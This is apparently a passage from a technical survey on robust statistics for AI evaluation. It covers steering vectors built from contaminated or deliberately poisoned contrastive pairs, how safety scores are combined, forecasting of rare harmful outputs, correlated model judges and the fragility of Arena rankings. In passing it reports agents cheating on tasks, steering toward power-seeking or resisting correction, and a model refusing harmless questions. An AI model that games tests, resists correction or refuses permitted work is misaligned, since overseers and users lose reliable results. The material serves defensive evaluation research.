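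Some extreme dimensions carry information about the text, which is another argument that they have a function. In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) found a dimension in Gemma-2-2B with a value of 2,048 on the start marker of a biology question. On later tokens, its value was highest for words such as "biology" (147) and "Krebs" (138), and in math questions it responded to mathematical terms. They also zeroed one dimension at a time throughout the model. Zeroing the most damaging dimension for each subject lowered Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on four-option questions from 73% to 22%. Guessing would be expected to give 25%, so the model had probably stopped working altogether, and the drop is weak evidence that each dimension stored knowledge of its subject.

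Researchers can measure activations well without settling this dispute, as long as they change only the copy they are measuring. Delisle and Tan, for example, remove the dominant direction from the autoencoder's input and restore it for the language model. If an intervention must alter the running model, replacing massive entries with their averages is much safer than setting them to zero. Removing a whole dimension is riskier even in a measurement, because in a case like Gemma's it would discard information about the text's topic along with the constant.

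## Computing steering vectors from contaminated examples

Steering changes a model's behavior by adding a fixed vector to its activations while it runs. Developers usually compute this steering vector from contrastive pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, a response that shows the behavior and a response that doesn't. The standard recipe is called difference of means:

1. Run the model on both responses in every pair, and record the activations at one chosen layer.
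2. Average the activations for the responses that show the behavior, and separately average those for the responses that don't.
3. Subtract the second average from the first to get the steering vector $v$.
4. When the model is in use, add $\alpha v$ to its activations at that layer. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the behavior and a negative one weakens it.

Both averages are ordinary means, so a single extreme activation can shift the steering vector arbitrarily far. With 800 pairs, moving one activation by a distance $L$ moves the steering vector by $L/800$. A massive activation that occurs in only a few examples can therefore distort the vector even when every pair is correct.

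### How contamination turns and shrinks the vector

Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the true means with and without the behavior, so the clean vector is $v=\mu_+-\mu_-$. If a share $s$ of the pairs have their two responses swapped, the expected vector is

$$[(1-s)\mu_++s\mu_-]-[(1-s)\mu_-+s\mu_+]=(1-2s)\,v.$$

Swapping the two examples in fewer than half of the pairs shortens the steering vector but doesn't change its direction. Swapping 20% of the pairs leaves 60% of the original length, and swapping 40% leaves 20%. Swapping more than half reverses the vector. A developer could undo the effect of 20% swaps by multiplying $\alpha$ by 1.67.

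More generally, if a share $s$ of the pairs comes from another source whose difference of means is $u$, the expected vector is $(1-s)v+su$. Swapping the labels gives $u=-v$. Pairs of random text have no consistent difference between their halves, so $u$ is about zero. Pairs that demonstrate another behavior pull the vector toward that behavior. The table shows the effect of replacing 30% of the pairs, assuming the other behavior's vector is as long as $v$.

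| What replaces 30% of the pairs | Cosine with the clean vector | Length along the clean direction |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | 1.00 | 70% |
| The same pairs with labels swapped | 1.00 | 40% |
| A behavior with cosine −0.67 to the intended one | 0.91 | 50% |
| A behavior with cosine 0.80 to the intended one | 0.98 | 94% |

Random error adds to this problem, and it matters more as swaps shrink the vector. Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the two means are 20 apart. With 800 examples on each side, the estimated vector has a random error of about 3.2. Its cosine with the true vector is 0.99 on clean data, 0.97 with 20% swaps and 0.78 with 40% swaps. Raising $\alpha$ would then amplify the error along with the signal. Real pairs share a prompt, which cancels some of this error.

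### The 2026 contamination experiments

In March 2026, Anderson and colleagues tested how well steering works when some of the examples are contaminated. They steered Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B toward six behaviors: coordinating with other AIs, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, trying to survive, and resisting correction. For each behavior, they computed the vector from 800 pairs and tested it on another 200. The main score was how much steering raised the model's preference for the answer that shows the behavior, measured in logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities).

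They chose $\alpha$ using the clean vector and kept it fixed for the contaminated ones, so contamination that shortened a vector without changing its direction also lowered its score.

Steering mostly held up when 10% to 20% of the pairs were bad, and often deteriorated quickly beyond that. The type of contamination made a large difference:

- **Random text.** Replacing pairs with strings of random characters had little effect on steering, even at 40%. The vector's angle hardly changed, but it became shorter.
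- **Swapped labels.** These did substantial harm above 20%, again by shortening the vector while its angle stayed nearly the same.
- **Another behavior.** Injected pairs changed both the angle and the length. When the injected behavior was opposed to the intended one, steering toward the intended behavior weakened and the model showed more of the injected one. When the two were similar, the changes were smaller, and the intended behavior sometimes even became stronger.

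These results fit the formulas well. At 20% contamination, even swapped labels leave 60% of the vector's length. In a separate test, Anderson and colleagues planted outliers among the activations to turn the vector by a chosen angle. Steering weakened on average as the angle grew, but vectors turned by a moderate angle often still worked.

In some cases, the injected pairs made Llama show more of the unwanted behavior but not Mistral and OLMo. Anderson and colleagues say that such discrepancies were in the minority.

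### The Lee-Valiant estimator

The most successful defense replaced each of the two means with a robust estimate. It comes from Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*, and the original algorithm is short:

1. Compute a rough center $\kappa$ from part of the data, using median of means in each coordinate.
2. Find the $t$ points farthest from $\kappa$.
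3. Average all the points, but count those $t$ points, and the ones used in the first step, as if they lay exactly at $\kappa$.

Anderson and colleagues describe a slightly different version, which starts from the ordinary mean and reduces the weight of points outside a central region according to their distance. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, tested a simpler version that deletes the farthest points and found it slightly more accurate than the original. In their tests, the share of deleted points matched the true share of bad data, which a developer would have to guess.

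With random text, the Lee-Valiant vector steered as well as the clean one up to 30% contamination. With swapped labels, it nearly matched the clean vector except at 40%. It mainly restored the lost length, and its angle stayed about the same as the contaminated vector's. It came close to the clean result when the injected behavior opposed the intended one, and it had almost no effect on uncontaminated data.

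A short calculation suggests why 40% swaps are so much harder. Among the examples labeled as showing the behavior, the contaminated mean lies a distance $s|v|$ from the center of the good examples and $(1-s)|v|$ from the center of the swapped ones. If both groups are equally spread out, the swapped examples' squared distance from that mean is larger by

$$(1-s)^2|v|^2-s^2|v|^2=(1-2s)\,|v|^2.$$

In the example with means 20 apart, this gap is 240 at 20% swaps, about 2.6 times the random variation in squared distance among good examples. At 40% swaps, the gap is 80, or 0.9 times the variation, so a rule that removes distant examples discards many good examples and keeps many swapped ones.

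The theorem behind the algorithm doesn't cover any of this. It assumes independent samples with no contamination, and its constants are enormous. Even at its loosest permitted settings, it requires about 28 billion samples. (*All-Purpose Mean Estimation over R* proves resistance to outliers for a different estimator by Lee and Valiant, which works only on single numbers.)

An attacker could also defeat a rule based on distance by placing a cluster of bad points no farther out than the good ones, as Diakonikolas and Kane describe. When Anderson and Phillips simulated this, the Lee-Valiant method did much worse than filters that look for directions in which the data is unusually spread out, and with heavy contamination it seemed to do worse than the ordinary mean. An attacker who can only edit text has less control over where the activations land, but *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack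 Surface* (2026) shows that deliberately poisoned steering pairs can still look like ordinary text.

### Why the other robust estimators did little

Anderson and colleagues also tried median of means, coordinate-wise pruning and quantum entropy scoring, a filter that checks for outliers in many high-variance directions at once. Most of these gave almost the same vector as ordinary means of the contaminated data. Computing the difference within each pair and then taking a robust mean of the differences did not consistently help either.

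Median of means fails here because randomly scattered bad examples shift nearly every block mean by a similar amount, which shifts the median of those means too. Anderson and Phillips use ten blocks by default, which puts 80 of the 800 examples in each. If 10% of the examples are bad, only about one block in 4,600 has none. *SNAP* (2026) reports the same problem in a comparison of methods for averaging vectors.

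Median of means nevertheless did well in Anderson and Phillips's simulations with 10% contamination. That is hard to explain if the bad points were scattered across blocks, but would make sense if they were stored together and filled a single block. Developers should therefore shuffle the data before testing this estimator.

Quantum entropy scoring often found no outliers at all. Like other filters, it stops removing points once the largest variance falls below a threshold, and the original threshold is too low when data are scarce. With 500 points in 500 dimensions, 10% of them bad, Anderson and Phillips found that the method kept deleting good points, ending with an error of 20.8 when the ordinary mean's was 2.5. They therefore raised the threshold to

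$$\Big(1+\sqrt{d/n}+10/\sqrt n\Big)^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ the number of points. This cut the error to 1.04, about what the mean of the good points alone would give. But for 800 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the new threshold is about 13 times the normal variance, and any contamination that stretches the data less than that goes unnoticed. The threshold also assumes that the activations have a variance of about 1. If they are much smaller and nobody rescales them, the filter will report a clean dataset whatever it contains.

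Anderson and colleagues attribute the failures to the good activations not being normally distributed and to steering data having more dimensions than examples. They tested the second explanation by computing vectors from 8,068 examples, about ten times as many as before. The results varied less but were otherwise much the same, and the Lee-Valiant estimator still removed only part of the damage.

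A shortage of data therefore isn't the whole problem, although the test doesn't rule it out as one cause. In theory, filtering needs $d/\epsilon^2$ examples, which is still about 100,000 at 20% contamination.

Non-normal data can't be the whole explanation either. Anderson and Phillips took real activations for the word "field" in 400 sentences about farmland and replaced some with activations from sentences about fields of study. In three of the four language models they used, the activations had more dimensions than there were sentences. Entropy scoring almost exactly recovered the clean mean in all four, provided it stopped after removing twice the expected share of bad points. Perhaps two meanings of a word separate more clearly than correct and incorrect examples of a behavior. If so, success on one kind of activation is weak evidence of success on another, and developers have to test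 the estimator by contaminating their own data.

### When the good examples look like the outliers

The Lee-Valiant estimator was least reliable when the injected behavior resembled the intended one. Anderson and colleagues replaced some of the wealth-seeking pairs with power-seeking pairs, whose steering vector has a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the wealth-seeking vector. The robust vector was closer to the power-seeking vector than the ordinary contaminated vector was, because the estimator had treated the wealth-seeking pairs as outliers.

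This can happen because distance from the center depends on a group's spread as well as its location. Suppose 20% of the examples are injected, their mean is 15 from the good examples' mean, and their variance is 10% lower in each of 4,096 dimensions. Their average squared distance from the contaminated mean is about 3,830, compared with about 4,105 for the good examples. The rule then removes mostly good examples, even though they are the majority.

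Robust means also can't help when most of the data share the flaw. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes a test on ten concepts where about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. With a method that centers activations on their overall mean, the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction. A robust estimator would probably make this worse by discounting the other 10%. Using known topic labels to remove the topic direction raised the score to 0.583. The paper's own method, which needs only concept labels, reached 0.543.

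Outside information about individual examples can also reduce contamination. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) select examples that a model probably saw during its own fine-tuning, and calculate how such a selection affects a contaminated mean. Suppose half the examples are unwanted, and the selection keeps 80% of the wanted ones and 10% of the unwanted ones. The unwanted share falls from 50% to 11%, which reduces the bias to 22% of its original size if the selection doesn't shift the mean of either group.

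In the experiments, the selected examples steered Tülu-3-8B about as well as random subsets of the same size. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was not known to have been trained on any of the candidate datasets, the selected examples did worse than random ones. The calculation shows what a good filter could do, but the experiments don't establish that this filter is better than none.

### Checking a steering vector before use

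The simplest check is to retune the vector's length on test questions with verified labels. Anderson and colleagues note that this would make steering almost immune to contamination that changes only the length, as random text and swapped labels mostly do. But retuning can't correct the angle, and it strengthens any injected behavior along with the intended one. Increasing the steering strength $\alpha$ too much also degrades the model's answers. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at normal strengths. A strength of 8 shifted the model's preferences on almost all of them, but often made its answers incoherent or off-topic.

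Two statistics can help identify a weak dataset before steering. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, studied six models and 38 multiple-choice datasets. They divided the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance within the two groups of activations, and this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how well steering worked. The average cosine between the steering vector and each pair's difference in activations was nearly as good a predictor.

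Label swaps lower both statistics. With 20% of labels swapped, the squared length falls to 36% of its clean value and the average cosine to about 60%. Pairs with a negative cosine are good candidates for rereading. Neither statistic shows that the vector represents the right behavior, since a dataset of clear examples of the wrong behavior would score well on both.

Developers therefore also need to test for behaviors they didn't intend. Anderson and colleagues warn that an injected behavior may go unnoticed because the intended one often changes little. A general ability test is also unlikely to reveal it, since contamination had little effect on their models' scores on 100 general-knowledge questions. A more direct test is to measure related behaviors, such as power-seeking when steering toward wealth-seeking, with and without the vector. Developers should repeat this test for each model,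 because Llama differed from the other two.

Finally, a developer can compute both the ordinary and the Lee-Valiant vector and compare their lengths and directions. A large difference is a reason to read the examples that the robust estimator discounted, because they may be errors or the best examples in the set. Simon and colleagues found similar differences when centering activations. In three of their 19 models, the cosine similarity between the mean and the geometric median was only 0.29 to 0.72.

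Close agreement between a robust estimate and the ordinary mean is weaker evidence that the data are clean, since most of the robust estimators in the steering experiments agreed with the mean even when up to 40% of the data were bad. Reading a dataset of 800 pairs at a minute each would take about 13 hours, and would catch swapped labels and random text that an estimator might miss.

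## Combining scores across tasks, scenarios and judges

An evaluation can produce thousands of results, which developers usually reduce to a single number. The average they choose determines which failures still affect that number.

Suppose a developer tests two AI systems in 25 scenarios. System A fails 1% of the time in every scenario. System B fails 25% of the time in one scenario and never fails in the other 24.

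| Summary | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failure rate | 1% | 1% |
| Median | 1% | 0% |
| Trimmed mean (one scenario dropped at each end) | 1% | 0% |
| Worst scenario | 1% | 25% |
| Chance of any failure when each scenario runs once | 22% | 25% |
| Chance of any failure in 20 runs of one random scenario | 18% | 4% |

B looks perfect by the median and the trimmed mean, and still would if it failed every time in its bad scenario. The mean includes those failures but doesn't distinguish the two systems. B even comes out ahead in the last row, because its failures are concentrated in a scenario most users never encounter.

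Which row matters depends on how people will use the system. The mean is the right estimand if all the scenarios are equally common in use. If the bad scenario makes up 20% of use, B fails 5% of the time and A still fails 1%. If an attacker can choose the scenario, the worst one matters most.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, uses the mean. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, for the Claude score). A model could score 4.1% by cheating in about one run in 25 in every scenario, or by cheating in every run of one scenario and almost never in the others. Gray Swan also publishes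 results for each environment, which help distinguish these cases.

A combined score depends on the unit being counted as well as on how the scores are averaged. In Gray Swan's public red-teaming competition of November 2026, participants trying to make models misbehave succeeded in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts, but 26% of participants (1,179 of 4,508) succeeded at least once.

### The interquartile mean in reinforcement learning

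Robust averages are easier to justify when tasks have incomparable scales, as they often do in reinforcement learning. Suppose an algorithm plays eight video games, and its scores, as multiples of a human player's, are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.3, 1.5 and 40. The mean is 5.6, although the algorithm beat the human in only three games. The 40 is correct, but it may reflect how that game awards points more than it reflects skill.

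*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. In the example it is 0.8. For normally distributed data, the variance of the interquartile mean is about 1.2 times that of the mean, compared with 1.57 times for the median. This fits the paper's finding that the interquartile mean needs fewer runs than the median for the same precision.

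They also recommended the stratified bootstrap for measuring uncertainty:

1. For each task, draw runs at random from that task's own results, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data.
2. Compute the interquartile mean, or any other summary, of the new dataset.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Agarwal and colleagues warn that these intervals are too narrow when there are only three runs per task. One reason is that values redrawn from three runs have, on average, two-thirds of the true variance, which makes the interval about 18% too narrow.

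The method is still in use. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) reports both the mean and the interquartile mean with stratified bootstrap intervals, so readers can see whether a few unusual runs account for a result.

For safety tests, a measure that keeps the bad results is usually more useful. One such measure is the optimality gap, which *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) reports alongside the interquartile mean. It counts only performance below a chosen threshold and ignores improvements above it. If the developer in the first example tolerates a failure rate of up to 5% in each scenario, A passes in every scenario and B fails in one, however well it does in the other 24.

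### Requiring every answer to be correct

A developer can also keep the mean and change the values being averaged. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

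Single-try accuracy is the average share of correct answers. The main measure, consistent accuracy, is the chance that four answers to each of the four questions in a family are all correct, which takes 16 correct answers. If $c$ of the six answers to a question were correct, the chance that four of them drawn at random are all correct is

$$\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}.$$

This is one third for $c=5$ and one fifteenth for $c=4$. Kelly and colleagues multiply the results for the four questions to get the family's score, then average the scores over all families. A family with one wrong answer out of 24 therefore has a single-try accuracy of 96% and a consistent accuracy of 33%.

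| Model | Single-try accuracy | Consistent accuracy | Consistent accuracy if every answer had the same independent chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |

The last column is the single-try accuracy raised to the 16th power. Actual consistency was much higher because each model's mistakes were concentrated in a minority of questions. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

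A robust average would hide nearly all of this. A family with any wrong answer scores at most one third, so a model with a mean above two thirds must have answered more than half of the families perfectly. The median family score is therefore 100% for each of the top 11 models, whose means range from 67.6% to 92.4%.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in their trial panels got wrong, so these scores don't estimate reliability on easy questions in general.

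### Glitched runs and broken questions

The consistent score is very sensitive to technical faults. If 1% of runs crashed at random and counted as wrong, a perfect model would score only 85%. Such runs are contamination in the ordinary sense, so there is a good case for removing them. Crashes usually leave an error message, which lets a developer remove only those runs, whereas a trimmed mean would also drop genuine failures.

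Technical errors affected only five of the 58,752 runs in Humanity's First Exam. Refusals had a larger effect. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of runs, which lowered its consistent accuracy from 67.4% to 63.0%. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures because the questions were harmless. This seems right, since a model that refuses to answer a harmless question has failed the person who asked it.

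Broken questions are harder to detect from scores. After testing the questions on people, Kelly and colleagues had 251 families left, and an audit removed 115 of them for problems such as ambiguity or wrong reference answers. With 46% of the families suspect, no average could have reliably replaced the audit. An outlier rule that drops questions with unusual failure rates might also remove sound ones. In one family that passed the audit, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 runs, compared with 11 failures on the other three questions combined. The rule would have dropped that variant, even though it was the most informative question.

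### Error bars for related questions and small samples

Kelly and colleagues report a margin of error of ±1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try accuracy, which comes from 3,264 answers. If those answers were independent, the margin would be about ±0.5 points. It is wider because a model tends to get the same question right or wrong every time, so repeated answers to a question add little information. About 370 independent answers would give the same margin.

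They calculated the margin with a clustered bootstrap, which redraws whole families with all their answers. The stratified bootstrap keeps the set of tasks fixed and redraws only the runs, so it measures how much the score would change if the same tasks were run again. The clustered version measures how much the score would change with new families of the same kind.

Suppose the developer knows System B's exact failure rate in every scenario. If the scenarios are fixed, the mean is 1% with no uncertainty. If the developer redraws the 25 scenarios with replacement, 36% of the new sets leave out the bad one and 26% include it more than once, so the 95% interval runs from 0% to 3%. This interval is the relevant one if the 25 scenarios represent many others that nobody has written. Faisal reports that Gray Swan's 25 scenarios share 11 environments. Scenarios from the same environment may therefore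 also fail together. The reported interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Bootstraps break down when a test finds no failures, because every redrawn dataset is then free of failures too. The Wilson interval avoids this. With no failures in $n$ independent trials, its upper limit at 95% confidence is

$$\frac{1.96^2}{n+1.96^2}.$$

Kelly and colleagues used this interval for the chance that a model solves at least one question in a family at least once, which was 100% for most models. With 136 families, the interval extends down to 97.3%. Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. After five clean runs of one scenario, the failure rate could still be as high as 43%. If B were run five times in its bad scenario, there would be a 24% chance of seeing no failures.

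### Composite indices

Developers who want one number for general ability face the same choices when they combine whole benchmarks instead of scenarios. The simplest index is a weighted mean, and the weights can decide the ranking. In Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 4 Hydrogen is 10 points more consistent than Claude Fable 5.2 on math and algorithmic questions, while Fable is 14.5 points more consistent on vision. The test has 51 vision families and 40 math families, and Fable leads overall by 4.8 points. An index made mostly of math questions would reverse the order.

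Standardizing each benchmark by the spread of the models' scores makes the scales comparable, but it can amplify noise. For example, each of the 18 models has between a 98.5% and 100% chance of solving at least one question in a family at least once. Standardization would give these differences of at most 1.5 points as much weight as differences of 70 points on the consistent score.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI introduced in 2025, instead treats each score as the product of one underlying ability. It gives every model a capability $C$ and every benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a slope $a$, and fits them so that scores are close to

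$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a benchmark in place of one of the competitors. Suppose two benchmarks have a slope of 1 and difficulties of 0 and 4. A model that scores 88% on the easy benchmark has a capability of 2, and so does a model that scores 12% on the hard one, so we can use the index to compare models that have no benchmark in common. OpenAI has its own index of the same name, which Mowshowitz (2026) covers in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of those models' system card.

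A single capability score describes a model well only if models that are strong on one benchmark are also strong on the others. When a model does worse on one of 30 benchmarks than its other results predict, the fit treats most of the gap as error and the capability score barely changes. For a safety benchmark, that gap may be the most important result, so a developer should report it separately.

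### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Even a complete table of results gives little information about failures too rare to appear in the test. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%, but a test of 1,000 such queries would almost certainly find none.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such risks from the tail itself. A trimmed mean discards the riskiest queries, while their method uses only the ten riskiest:

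1. For each test query, measure the probability $p$ that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. This can be tiny even if the behavior never appears in the test.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$, which gives the riskiest query to expect among $n$.

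The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the study of maxima and minima. For a wide class of distributions, the logarithm of the share of values above a high threshold falls almost linearly as the threshold rises.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has $-\log p=16$ (a probability of about one in 9 million), and the riskiest of 1,000 has $-\log p=8$ (about one in 3,000). Ten times as many queries halve $-\log p$, so the forecast is 4 (about 1.8%) for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 2 (about 13.5%) for the riskiest of 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably not elicit the behavior, yet the forecast is that the riskiest of 100,000 will elicit it more than one time in eight.

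Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries per substance and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

| | Extreme-value method | Normal curve fitted to all the scores |
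|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The extreme-value forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Forecasts improved with larger test sets. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

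A fit to ten points is sensitive to which queries are in the test, and replacing it with a robust fit wouldn't add information about the tail. The method also assumes that people will send the same kinds of queries after deployment as in the test. It can't predict a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the test, because the tail of ordinary queries contains no sign of it. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is quick to compute but only approximates the probability of any harmful answer.

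Measuring $p$ by ordinary sampling takes many samples when harmful answers are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number with importance sampling. They sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. An answer that the copy gives 100 times as often as the original counts as one hundredth of an answer. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. Clipping large weights would make the estimates more stable but could only lower the estimated risk.

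Rare failures can also change which model looks safer. Angell and colleagues tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when they answered once by always choosing the most likely next word. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

"At least one in 10,000" is a maximum over a request's answers, so one mistake by the automatic judge can change the result for that request. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as harmful for a perfectly safe model. The actual error rate was probably much lower, since only 17.9% of requests were marked as harmful for the safest model, Olmo-3-7B. Estimating each request's probability of a harmful answer is less fragile, although Angell and colleagues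 found that even innocent rewording could change that probability by several orders of magnitude.

### Panels of model judges

Many evaluations have no answer key, so developers use language models as judges, often combining several and hoping their mistakes cancel out. Suppose an answer deserves 6 out of 10 and five judges give it 5.8, 6, 6.2, 10 and 10. The mean is 7.6 and the median is 6.2, so the two inflated scores barely affect the median. Now suppose three of the judges overrate confident prose, and the scores are 5.8, 6, 8, 8 and 8. The mean is 7.2 and the median is 8, so the median is now less accurate than the mean, because most of the judges are biased in the same way.

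In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how often judges make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets about the relation between sentences. In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority vote of 100 people.

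The average correlation between two judges' errors on MNLI was 0.39. Nine such judges are equivalent to $9/(1+8\times0.39)\approx2.2$ independent ones, by the formula that Afrin and Shihab use for reward models. Five are equivalent to 2.0, and no number of judges would be equivalent to more than 2.6.

| Dataset | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the majority vote | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
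|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 92% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96% |

For the last column, Kohli simulated judges that made each kind of mistake as often as the real ones, on items of similar difficulty, but independently of one another. The real judges were all wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, whereas independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine real judges gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time, so unanimity is much weaker evidence than it looks.

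Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But ambiguity doesn't seem to be the main cause. The effective number for human annotators on MNLI was 5.8, and differences in difficulty explained at most about a third of the gap on any dataset. The table also doesn't show that a developer should rely on one judge, because the best judge is easier to identify afterwards than in advance.

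Better voting rules helped little. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy and also tried the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's pattern of errors from the votes. Even with access to the correct answers, these rules closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy. They can discount a poor judge but don't account for judges that make the same mistakes.

CARE, a 2025 method by Zhao and colleagues, models the correlations between judges, and Kohli reports that it reduces aggregation error by up to 25%. An example shows why the gain from such methods is limited. Suppose three judges have errors with variance 1, two of them always make the same error, and the third's errors are independent of theirs. With equal weights, the average has an error variance of 0.56. The best weights, a quarter for each of the duplicates and half for the third judge, reduce it only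 to 0.50.

Agreement between two judges is also weak evidence that either is right. Kelly and colleagues report in Humanity's First Exam that two models from different companies assigned the same cause to 84% of the failures they classified. This shows that the labels are repeatable but doesn't rule out shared mistakes. The scores themselves are better supported, because the judge compared each answer with a reference. A model from another company reviewed the answers marked wrong and considered only 3% of them possibly correct, but this check could not find wrong answers that the judge had accepted.

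Human labels can reveal errors that the judges share. On the MNLI items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, half of the mistakes were calling a pair of sentences contradictory when it wasn't, although only 16.5% of all pairs were contradictory. A developer who knows this can send contradiction verdicts to people for review. However, Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

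## Ranking models from crowdsourced votes

Public leaderboards ask large numbers of people to vote, so they need neither an answer key nor a panel of model judges. The best known is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. By October 2026 investors valued it at $3.1 billion, as IT之家 reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

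### From votes to scores

In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer before learning which models they were. Arena then fits the Bradley-Terry model with one score per language model, choosing the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win for each side. Simple win rates would be misleading because models face different opponents, and winning 60% of votes against strong rivals may be more impressive than winning 70% against weak ones.

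A single vote has limited influence on these scores. Suppose model A has taken part in 10,000 votes, and let $p$ be its fitted chance of winning a given vote. If $p(1-p)$ averages 0.2 over those votes, removing one of A's losses raises its score by about $p/2{,}000$. The increase is 0.00025 for a loss to an equal opponent, 0.00048 for a loss to a much weaker one ($p=0.95$), and at most 0.0005 for any loss.

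The order of two models is not protected in this way. If model A is 0.0008 behind model B, which is in first place, B's fitted chance of beating A is only 50.02%. Removing two of A's losses to weak opponents then puts A in first place, even though the scores hardly change.

The breakdown point doesn't measure this kind of fragility. To push A's score to infinity, someone would have to remove all of its losses, which could be thousands of votes. For a ranking, the more useful number is the smallest share of votes whose removal changes the order. Unlike the breakdown point, this share depends heavily on the dataset, especially on the gap between the two models.

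### Searching for the votes that matter most

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, give a fast way to look for such a set of votes. Trying every possible set is out of the question, so they use influence to pick a candidate and then check it:

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes, and note which models are in the top $k$.
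2. Pair each model inside the top $k$ with each model outside it, and start with the pair whose scores are closest.
3. Estimate how much removing each vote would narrow the gap between the two.
4. Drop the votes that would narrow it most, up to a chosen share of the data, such as 1%.
5. Refit the model without those votes. If the two models have changed places, stop. Otherwise move on to the next pair.

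The estimate in the third step comes from the influence function of classical robust statistics. For vote $n$, let $x_n$ be a vector with 1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 elsewhere. Let $y_n$ be 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and $p_n$ its fitted chance of winning. Removing the vote changes the scores by about

$$-(X^\top V X)^{-1}x_n\,(y_n-p_n),$$

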